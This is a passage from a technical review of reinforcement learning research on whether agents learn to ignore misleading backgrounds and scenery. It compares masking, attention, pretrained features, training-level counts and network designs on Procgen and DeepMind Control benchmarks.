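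The researchers then looked more closely at six of the tasks with lists of numbers. They added layer normalization, a standard operation that keeps a network's features on a similar scale. The table shows the average score across the six tasks before and after this change.

| Method | Uses a behavioural distance | Also trained to predict | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
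| SAC | No | – | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Rewards and next features | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Rewards and next features | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Rewards and next features | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | – | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Rewards and next features | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Next features | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalization, DeepMDP more than doubled its score and matched SimSR, which already had its own form of normalization. DBC makes the same two predictions as DeepMDP and adds a behavioural distance, but it scored 478 points lower when both had layer normalization. Adding the distance seems to have hurt performance more than it helped in these tasks. SimSR's performance dropped substantially when Luo and colleagues stopped training its encoder to predict the next features.

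Scores can't show directly whether an encoder has ignored a distraction, so the researchers also measured a denoising factor:

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the features of the same situation under different distractions, and N is the average distance between the features of randomly chosen situations. If P is 1 and N is 4, the factor is 0.6. A perfect encoder has a factor of 1 because changing the distraction doesn't change its features.

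To test the behavioural distance by itself, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder on data collected by a SAC agent. This encoder did not affect the agent's choices, so every objective could learn from the same kind of behaviour. Training it only on a behavioural distance removed some of the distraction, but training it only to predict its own features at the next step generally removed more. They conclude that the distance adds little by itself.

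In 2021, Tomar and colleagues similarly found that when learning from images, a simple baseline trained to predict rewards and its own next features could compete with more elaborate methods. Luo and colleagues caution that earlier evaluations, including that one, reported inconsistent results for the same algorithms.

Training an encoder to predict its next features doesn't reliably remove misleading backgrounds. In Luo and colleagues' six-task experiments, the distractions were random numbers that changed at every step. This objective favours dropping them because the encoder can't predict them. A game's theme, however, usually stays the same throughout a level, so a feature that records desert walls is easy to predict from one step to the next. The objective doesn't push the encoder to remove that feature, and if the desert also predicts reward, training on rewards encourages the encoder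 to keep it.

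## Do masks, attention and pretrained vision features help?

A designer can put a filter in front of a network instead of training the whole network to ignore the background. The filter may darken parts of the image, pass on only a few regions, or supply features that another network learned from photographs. Such filters help simulated robots cope with unrelated video, and one raises Procgen scores considerably. But a filter trained on reward may learn to keep scenery that predicts reward, and the regions a filter selects can still show the theme.

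### Learning a mask from value errors

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) adds a small network called the Masker to SAC. The Masker gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the pixel by that number before the image reaches the encoder, so a low number darkens the pixel. It has about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the original network. It learns only from the errors of the critic, SAC's value function, with no labels for which pixels matter.

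If MaDi's Masker hides the robot's leg, the value estimates get worse, so training uncovers the leg again. Leaving a fixed backdrop visible does no harm during training, so MaDi alters the training images strongly, for example by overlaying photographs. The irrelevant pixels then look different each time the agent replays a stored image, but the value target stays the same. Hiding those pixels makes the target easier for the critic to predict. Grooten and colleagues report that MaDi matched or beat earlier methods on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, the Distracting Control Suite and a reaching task with a real robot arm.

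Bertoin and Rachelson, who devised CLOP, wrote *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with two colleagues. Their method measures how much the estimated value changes when each pixel changes. It then makes a mask that keeps the pixels with the largest effect, typically the top 2% to 5%, or about 140 to 350 pixels of an 84 by 84 image. An extra part of the network, with about 1.6 million parameters, learns to reproduce this mask from the encoder's features. Grooten and colleagues point out that the method uses its masks to train better features and doesn't apply them to every image the agent receives.

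Both methods use the value function to determine what is important. If the value function has learned to associate deserts with short levels, desert pixels affect its estimates, and the saliency map marks them as important.

A small calculation shows how far augmentation can protect a mask from such a cue. Suppose a background is either +1 or −1, and the reward still to come is v above average with the first and v below average with the second. Nothing else in the image predicts the difference. The network predicts k times the background, where k is the mask's value multiplied by the critic's weight. As in MaDi, half of the training images are originals and half are altered. If the alteration replaces the background with a random one, the average squared error is

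½(v − k)² + ½(v² + k²)

If the background doesn't predict reward, v and the best k are both zero, so the network loses nothing by hiding the background. If v isn't zero, the best k is v/2, so the network relies on the background half as much as it would without augmentation, and the mask has to leave it at least partly visible. An overlay that blends the two backgrounds equally doesn't reduce this reliance at all, because the best k is then v.

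A real mask could preserve the cue even better. The Masker looks at each image before deciding what to hide, so it could learn to show familiar backgrounds and darken unfamiliar ones. Completely replacing the background in every training image would remove the incentive to do this, but the experimenter would need to know which pixels were background.

### Fewer connections in Procgen

A mask can also fail to hide the right things in a new level. The network that produces the mask learned from the same few levels as the policy, so a new background may cause it to fail in the same way. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, try to solve this by building the mask into the policy network.

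Their network first turns the image into a grid of features, each labelled with its position. It then uses attention, an operation in which each part of the image takes in information from other parts, with weights calculated from their content. For every pair of parts i and j, the network also decides at random whether to keep the connection:

P(keep connection) = σ(q_i · k_j + β)

Here q_i and k_j are lists of numbers calculated from the two parts, σ converts the result into a probability, and β sets how many connections are kept at the start of training. In the first attention layer, whether a connection is kept depends only on the two parts it links, so an unfamiliar cloud elsewhere can't change whether the agent attends to a nearby enemy. Later layers use information from several parts, but only what the earlier masks passed on.

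Because information can travel through several layers, Horsch and colleagues count the complete paths from the input to the output. They add a penalty

(α − paths kept / paths possible)²

with α set to 0.05, so the network aims to keep 5% of the paths.

The experiment compared four kinds of agent, each trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game, and tested on 100 unseen levels. All four used the same PPO settings and convolutional image encoder. The first was a standard network, the second added attention, the third put a pixel mask like MaDi's in front of the attention network, and the fourth was the new method.

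| Game | Standard, unseen levels | Attention, unseen levels | Pixel mask, unseen levels | Sparse attention, unseen levels | Attention, training levels | Sparse attention, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 | 14.42 | 26.51 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 | 3.19 | 9.33 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 | 7.69 | 9.19 |
| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 | 9.68 | 9.51 |
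| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 | 5.33 | 13.24 |
| FruitBot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 | 31.45 | 32.49 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 | 6.46 | 8.36 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 | 9.74 | 9.75 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 | 5.78 | 9.77 |
| StarPilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 | 37.27 | 48.61 |

On unseen levels, sparse attention nearly tripled the ordinary attention network's score in Dodgeball, from 3.85 to 10.95, but raised it only from 4.88 to 5.41 in Maze. Horsch and colleagues say this is because an agent can do well in Dodgeball by reacting to nearby walls, enemies and balls, but needs almost the whole layout to find its way through a maze. The pixel mask, MaDi, did better than ordinary attention in four games and worse in six, but this may not be a fair test because the researchers don't mention the strong augmentation that MaDi depends on.

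Much of the gain seems to have little to do with discarding misleading details, because sparse attention also raised the training score, from 5.33 to 13.24 in Dodgeball and from 5.78 to 9.77 in Maze. An agent that stops using such details to recognise its training levels should score about the same on them, or a little lower. The generalization gap widened in eight of the ten games, and in Maze it grew from 0.90 to 4.36 points. Sparse attention evidently made these games easier to learn. CoinRun is the clearest exception. Its training score fell slightly while its score on unseen levels rose, but the standard network did just as well there.

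Horsch and colleagues also show which parts of sample levels the agents attended to. In Dodgeball, the sparse network focused on the player's surroundings, and the pixel-masked network also used parts of the walls that could identify the level. These are single examples, and the researchers didn't vary the backgrounds separately from the layouts.

Limiting the number of connections restricts where a policy gets information, but not what kind of information it gets. A desert theme is visible almost everywhere, whereas an enemy is in only one place, so a policy that attends only to the area around its character can still detect the theme from the walls.

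### Attention that follows the agent's actions

Two world models from 2026 train their attention without reward, mainly through inverse dynamics, which means predicting the agent's action from what changed between two images. A passing car in a background video gives no clue to the force applied to a robot's joint, so attending to the car doesn't help predict the action.

StarWM, the world model that Zhang and colleagues tested on Reacher with ordered and shuffled video, divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid. Four learned queries attend to the cells, and what they select goes into the world model. A second stream helps redraw the rest of the image but doesn't feed the world model, and the program discards it when the agent practises in imagined experience. The attention learns from inverse dynamics and from the signal favouring content that stays similar within an episode. Errors in redrawing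 the image don't affect the attention, so a large background can't attract it just by covering many pixels.

Zhang and colleagues built StarWM on DreamerV3 and compared it with both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which doesn't reconstruct images. A variant called StarWM-R also trains the attention to predict reward. The table gives the average over six DeepMind Control tasks, with three runs of each. Agents trained for 3 million steps with ordered video and 1 million in the other two conditions.

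| Agent | Plain background | Video in order | Video frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | – | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | – | 538 | 542 |

StarWM did much better than DreamerV3 with either kind of video, though not in every task. In Ball in Cup with ordered video, StarWM scored 114 and DreamerV3 scored 118. The ball moves only when the cup pulls it, so inverse dynamics does little to direct attention to it, and StarWM-R scored 304. In Reacher, which isn't among the six tasks, DreamerV3 scored 881 with ordered video, more than either version of StarWM.

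The ablations support keeping the training signals apart. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues also trained the attention on errors from image reconstruction and the world model. In another, they removed inverse dynamics and the similarity signal, so that only the world model's errors trained the attention.

| What trains the attention | Walker Walk, plain | Walker Walk, shuffled video | Cheetah Run, plain | Cheetah Run, shuffled video |
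|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics and similarity (StarWM) | 952 | 873 | 752 | 466 |
| Those signals, reconstruction and the world model | 811 | 181 | 642 | 182 |
| The world model only | 943 | 135 | 881 | 199 |

With every signal active, attention spread almost evenly over the image. Without inverse dynamics and the similarity signal, only one of the four queries reliably attended to the walker against a video background. On a plain background, the same version outperformed StarWM in Cheetah Run, so focused attention seems to matter mainly when the background contains distractions.

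*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), by contrast, masks the image before it reaches the encoder. It also starts from DreamerV3 and an 8 by 8 grid, but it sets the mask using its memory of earlier steps rather than the current image. It multiplies each block of pixels by a partly random mask value during training, and it reconstructs only the masked image. A penalty favours masks that show less of the image, while inverse dynamics stops the model from hiding everything.

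Islam and Huber tested TaskSense and DreamerV3 on six control tasks with a random video frame behind the robot at every step. After 500,000 steps, TaskSense averaged 490 over five runs and DreamerV3 averaged 397. Three tasks account for 96% of that difference: Walker Run (531 against 286), Walker Walk (894 against 738) and Cheetah Run (402 against 267). Both agents largely failed in Cartpole Swingup and Hopper Hop. Islam and Huber say that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 without distractions, but it averaged 708 against DreamerV3's 777, and in Walker Run it scored 474 against 724. TaskSense's mask probably hides something useful when there are no distractions.

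In Islam and Huber's ablations, performance dropped substantially when they removed inverse dynamics or when the mask was not random. It dropped less when the model reconstructed the full image. They attribute the benefit of random masks to training on many partial views of the same scene. Some of TaskSense's advantage may therefore come from an effect like Cutout's rather than from finding and hiding the background.

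Of the two main kinds of scenery in a platform game, inverse dynamics would tend to keep scrolling clouds but not desert walls. The clouds help to identify the action, while the walls don't because they look the same before and after a jump. Li and colleagues' subtraction would also tend to keep the clouds. Islam and Huber acknowledge a related limitation, that the details which reveal an action may not be the ones that matter for later reward.

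StarWM could also keep the desert walls, because its similarity signal favours features that, like a theme, stay constant within an attempt and differ between levels. Zhang and colleagues found support for this concern in an experiment with simple shapes, where they added an object that the agent couldn't affect and whose colour stayed fixed throughout each episode. The reward was random noise, so the colour was useless for predicting it, but StarWM's features still recorded the colour almost perfectly. StarWM seems much better at discarding backgrounds that change at every step. In a related test with 20 such images, a classifier could identify the current background from DreamerV3's features 82% of the time, but from StarWM's only 5% of the time, which is chance.

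### Features learned from photographs

A pretrained encoder learns to describe images before the agent starts to play. Yuan and colleagues introduced PIE-G in 2022, which uses a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. Grooten and colleagues note that such an encoder can improve generalisation. A network that has to recognise a dog on grass, sand or a sofa needs features that respond to the dog and change little with its surroundings. If the designer freezes the network, it can't learn from the agent's rewards to associate desert backgrounds with short levels.

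*GIRL* (Hiremath, 2026) applies this idea to a world model, using DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled photographs. Hiremath argues that DINOv2's summary of an image changes much less when the background changes than when the robot's posture does, but reports no measurements of either. GIRL uses the summary to guide the world model's predictions, and penalises the model if its own features can't reproduce the summary. However, an ordinary encoder still receives the whole image and the model still learns to reconstruct it, so the model can still pick up information about the background.

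Hiremath compared several versions on three control tasks with a random video frame as the backdrop in each episode. The scores are interquartile means over ten runs per task, scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is expert play.

| Agent | Score with distracting backdrops |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.54 |
| GIRL without image guidance | 0.65 |
| GIRL with an encoder of DINOv2's size trained on the task | 0.63 |
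| GIRL with DINOv2 | 0.76 |

The third row matters most because it suggests that the benefit comes from DINOv2's pretraining rather than its size. However, GIRL keeps half of its lead over DreamerV3 without any image guidance. The figures also need independent confirmation because they come from a single-author preprint that lists one improvement as 0.00 and includes a graph labelled as a placeholder, with code promised for later.

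Procgen would be a harder test for such features. DINOv2 divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide, so by Hiremath's count a 64 by 64 frame has only about 20, compared with 256 for a 224 by 224 photograph. One patch could contain an enemy, a piece of wall and some sky. Small objects are already a problem for StarWM's finer grid. When Zhang and colleagues halved the walker's height and width, its score with shuffled video fell from about 850 to 350. Procgen's characters and hazards are small too. They are also drawings, and a network that separates animals from lawns in photographs may not separate a cartoon saw from a painted hill. Hiremath tested only robot control and manipulation, and left tasks with discrete actions, such as Procgen's button presses, for later work.

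The rest of the agent can still learn a false cue when the encoder is frozen. Suppose a change of background shifts one of the frozen features by 0.1, while a change of posture shifts another by 1. A later layer can make the two features equally influential by multiplying the first by 10, and it will tend to do so if the background predicts reward in training. GIRL has such a layer, which is trained alongside the world model and learns how to combine DINOv2's features.

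### Has anyone tied the scenery to reward?

The experiments on sparse attention, StarWM, TaskSense and GIRL don't test what happens when scenery predicts reward during training and then stops predicting it. The two simulated benchmarks used for MaDi don't deliberately create such a link either. The high scores therefore show that these filters can cope with irrelevant or unfamiliar scenery, but not that they would remove a false reward cue.

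StarWM's ordered videos come closest to a misleading reward cue, though by accident. Each clip starts from its first frame at the beginning of an episode. In Cartpole Swingup, reward tends to rise with time, so a later frame can predict more reward, at least until the clip repeats. StarWM-R's attention learns from reward and could have picked up this cue, but its attention maps follow the cart and pole, and it scored 771 where StarWM scored 308. The pole's angle predicts reward far better than elapsed time does, so the agent had little need for the video. The clips also started from their first frame in the test, so the score can't show whether the agent used them to track time.

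## Do more levels or different networks remove the reliance?

Training on thousands of levels nearly closes the generalization gap in CoinRun, and better network designs raise scores on new levels across Procgen. More levels weaken links between scenery and reward that arise by chance, but not links that the generator creates. It's less clear whether better networks rely less on scenery, because the Procgen experiments on network design haven't varied scenery separately from layout.

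### How many levels close the gap

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained some CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent played for 256 million steps. They compared NatureCNN, an older network with three convolutional layers, to IMPALA, which has 15 layers and connections that let information skip some of them. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over five runs.

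| Training levels | NatureCNN, training levels | NatureCNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 98.13 | 97.29 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
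| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

IMPALA's gap shrank from 33 points with 100 levels to less than 1 point with 8,000. NatureCNN's gap was still 1.7 points with 16,000 levels, and that gap had narrowed partly because its training score fell by ten points.

The same study included two other games. In CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins over a larger level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.04 on those levels and 2.22 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the scores were 11.71 and 11.38. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find a goal while seeing only the 9 by 9 cells around it. The gap between scores on training levels and new ones was 24 points with 1,000 training levels and 12 with 16,000, and it fell below 1 only with 64,000.

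RandomMazes has almost no scenery, since each cell contains only a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. Yet closing the generalization gap took eight times as many levels as in CoinRun. Layouts alone can evidently produce a large gap that takes many levels to close, so the CoinRun curves don't show how much of the overfitting involved backgrounds.

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 across Procgen, with 100 to 100,000 levels per game, and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports a similar number for its Procgen tasks, but only 1,000 for MiniGrid, a set of less varied grid worlds.

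In many Procgen games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, then climbed to 15.15 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the natural progression from easy to hard levels in a large set, which helps the agent learn skills that work in all of them.

Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that a generalization gap is easier to interpret alongside the score from random play. On new Heist levels, PPO agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps scored 2.88, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3.15 earned by random play. Training for 25 million steps raised their score on the training levels to 6.94 but didn't improve their play on new ones. Nearly everything these agents learned was therefore specific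 to the training levels, though the scores can't show whether it concerned layout or scenery.

Keshari also found that scores depend on how an agent uses its policy's probabilities to choose actions. In Miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from their policy, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below the 1.17 from random play. Gaps measured under different rules for choosing actions are therefore hard to compare.

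### Does the network stop using the background?

"Understanding RL Vision" applied attribution to CoinRun's value function and identified interpretable features only in networks trained on many levels. The paper therefore proposes the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training levels vary enough at that level of abstraction. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the paper found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects.

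The "only if" part rests on the idea that, without enough variety, training doesn't favour general features over details of particular levels. The "if" part is less strict. Variety can't guarantee interpretable features, because the features must also be useful for the task, but the researchers expect the rule to hold often.

To test the hypothesis, they first trained the 100-level network described earlier, whose value estimates relied on background objects. They then trained two networks for each of seven training-set sizes, and two researchers separately rated eight features of every network. A feature got a high rating if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and had a sensible effect on the value estimate. Background objects weren't supposed to matter, so the rating partly measures reliance on them. The table gives averages over both networks and, for the last column,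 both raters.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

Features became more interpretable over roughly the same range in which the gap closed. This fits the idea that varied levels make a network rely less on irrelevant objects, but the interpretability ratings are rough. Ratings for networks trained on 100 levels ranged from 4% to 53%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

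They also retrained the network with randomly generated drawings of the game's objects to make the images more varied. They hoped this would help with another technique, which creates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, but the technique still produced only clouds of colour. They suspect that an agent can solve CoinRun by detecting small arrangements of pixels, even when the drawings vary. More visual variety therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to recognise whole objects.

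### Why more levels don't break a built-in link

As calculated earlier, chance links between backgrounds and short levels almost disappear when a game has 10,000 training levels instead of 200. But a link built into the generator becomes clearer with more levels. Suppose the generator makes 80% of desert levels short. If the training set contains only four desert levels, there is an 18% chance that at most half of them are short, which would hide the link. With 200 desert levels, that chance is practically zero.

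An agent that relies on this link will also do well on new levels from the same generator, because most of their deserts are short too. The generalization gap can therefore close even though the agent still relies on the link.

A well-known example in CoinRun involves the coin's position rather than the scenery. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can earn full reward by learning to run right. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on this problem, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as agents need to close the generalization gap in Procgen games. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent collected it in only 59.13% of levels. Some of those successes may have been accidental, since an agent running right can bump into the coin.

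Changing the generator is more effective. Di Langosco and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the more training levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often agents ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere.

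The earlier example with two numbers shows why even occasional exceptions help. The agent had to cancel s using x, which is always reliable, and y, with weights α and 1 − α. If y has the wrong sign in a share ε of the training levels, the average squared error is

4ε(1 − α)²s²

The best choice is α = 1 for any ε above zero. But when only 2% of levels are exceptions, the error from relying on y is 25 times smaller than when half of them are, so training corrects the mistake more slowly.

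### Drawing scenery independently of layout

For scenery, the equivalent fix is to use two seeds, one for the layout and one for the appearance. If the generator ties themes to difficulty, as Obstacle Tower does, it can instead choose the theme independently of the floor number. That removes the built-in link, but others can still arise by chance in a small set of levels. To prevent those too, the program has to choose new scenery for every attempt at a level.

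In the standard test on 200 levels, an agent plays each level about 400 times if an attempt lasts 300 steps. With 50 backgrounds and a new draw each time, every layout appears about eight times with every background. The background then provides almost no information about the layout:

P(layout | background) ≈ P(layout)

This doesn't stop an agent from memorising the layouts. A scrolling background can still reveal how far the character has come, unless the program varies its starting position and speed. A theme can also still predict low reward if it makes an important object hard to see. For example, Obstacle Tower's brown theme may make keys hard to see.

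Independent scenery also has drawbacks. Ko and Ok's experiments showed that more variety makes learning harder. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* notes that training on more levels usually requires more interaction with the game. A standard run of 200 million steps already takes about 24 GPU-hours and 60 CPU-hours per game, according to Cobbe and colleagues. The agent may also lose a useful signal. In Obstacle Tower, Moorish walls indicate that the agent has reached the harder floors, so ignoring them could be a disadvantage in the unmodified game. None of these studies measured the drawbacks of using separate seeds.

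### Network size and memorization

A better network can score higher on new levels and still depend on a misleading cue. In *Sonic*, Song and colleagues found that an agent could reach its training target seeing only the scoreboard and timer. When they trained agents on the full image with the scoreboard blacked out, the average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. IMPALA gained at least as much as the weaker NatureCNN, so its better design had not stopped it from relying on the scoreboard.

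Song and colleagues also tested network size in tasks where only the irrelevant part of the observation differed between levels. In the linear control problem, replacing the single layer of weights with a stack of linear layers narrowed the generalization gap, and so did widening a two-layer stack. This happened even though a stack of linear layers can represent only policies that a single layer can also represent. In simulated control tasks, the benefit depended on the task and the type of network. Adding layers with tanh activations helped in CartPole but could make HalfCheetah harder to learn.

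They then tested memorisation directly. For each level, a different random network turned the task's state into half an image, and the agent saw only that half. No policy could decode every possible level, so the agent could succeed only by memorising how to decode the ones it trained on. The results below are from a linear control task.

| Network | Parameters | Levels it could memorise | Levels it couldn't memorise |
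|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | – | 2 |

Adding parameters to a network changes which solution gradient descent finds. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters favour simpler policies, even though they might be expected to help the network memorise.

A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose one input is reliable in all ten training levels, and each level also has its own irrelevant input that works equally well there. If each input has a single weight that starts at 0.01, training ends with a weight of about 0.90 on the reliable input and 0.10 on each irrelevant one. The reliable input's weight grows faster because it reduces the error in all ten levels.

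Now suppose each input passes through two equal weights whose product starts at 0.01. Each product grows in proportion to its size, so the reliable input's early lead compounds. Training ends with a product of about 0.98 for the reliable input and 0.016 for each irrelevant one. But if the irrelevant input is the same in every level, both products grow at the same rate and end at 0.5. Extra layers therefore don't help with a link that holds throughout the training set. Song and colleagues' networks are more complicated, so this example only illustrates how extra layers can reduce memorization.

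The memorisation results support only limited conclusions. IMPALA has only 4% more parameters than NatureCNN, so the difference between them probably comes from their design rather than their size. IMPALA-LARGE may simply have been unable to learn from the scrambled images. In CoinRun, IMPALA easily overfit to 100 levels, scoring 99.39 on those and 66.58 on new ones. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier study of mazes and grid worlds in which networks with more parameters memorised more.

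They also trained 16 networks, including several designed to classify photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Inception-ResNet-v2 did best, and an attention-based network called RMC did worst. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so depth alone made little difference.

Even the better scores are not impressive. To find out what score was trivially achievable in Procgen's CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent that couldn't see the screen, and it scored about 5. Half of Song and colleagues' networks scored 5 or less on new levels, though in a somewhat different version of the game.

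### Newer network designs in Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues found in 2020 that widening the IMPALA network improved scores on new Procgen levels, while NatureCNN learned almost nothing. Their 2018 results suggest that a better network helps only with enough training levels. After training on 100 CoinRun levels, the two networks scored about the same on new levels, but after training on 4,000, IMPALA led by 17.5 points.

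In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the network several consecutive images at once, used convolutions that work across time as well as space, and widened the layers. Together, these changes reduced the optimality gap, which measures how far scores fall short of the best possible, from 0.58 to 0.36. A smaller optimality gap can come from better play on all levels, so it doesn't necessarily mean a smaller generalization gap.

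Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, changed how IMPALA passes information to its final layers. The standard network turns its final 8 by 8 grid of features into one long list, with separate weights for every position. Impoola instead averages each feature over the whole grid:

average = (1/64) × sum of the feature's values in the 64 cells

At twice the original width, Impoola has 409,488 parameters, compared with 1,441,680 for IMPALA. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on new levels, with 35% fewer parameters.

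The improvement was greatest in games where the character moves around a fixed view, such as BigFish. The researchers think this is because Impoola depends less on exact positions. When they shifted the fish in BigFish while keeping the background still, Impoola's choice of actions changed less than IMPALA's.

Averaging should make it harder for an agent to use the position of a scrolling cloud, but it doesn't remove the theme. If a feature has a value of 1 in the 40 of 64 cells that contain desert texture, its average is about 0.63. A feature with a value of 1 in the single cell that contains an enemy averages only 0.016. The theme may therefore produce a stronger signal than the enemy. Averaging also has no clear benefit in scrolling games. On the easy setting, IMPALA had the advantage in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training, and Impoola finished ahead only on the hard setting.

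In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) tested the Impoola and IMPALA networks with images from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, Impoola reached 0.674 on new levels at the highest resolution, while IMPALA's best was 0.527, at 80 by 80. In the widest Impoola network, the gap between scores on training and new levels narrowed from about 0.30 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. Training took about 2.7 times as long with the largest images as with the usual 64 by 64 ones.

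The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, including Dodgeball and StarPilot, and small in CoinRun and Jumper. This suggests that sharper images helped mainly by making objects easier to see. In StarPilot, saliency maps showed that Impoola's policy responded to a smaller share of the image, and less to the background, as resolution increased. The value function still responded to large parts of the scene. Because the policy and value function share an encoder, training the value function could still add information about scenery to the features the policy uses.

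None of these newer studies changes the scenery while keeping the layout fixed, or ties the scenery to reward and then breaks the link. Song and colleagues' synthetic tests isolate irrelevant information, but they use scrambled numbers instead of game scenery. The BigFish test comes closest among the Procgen studies, but it moves the fish and does not change the background.
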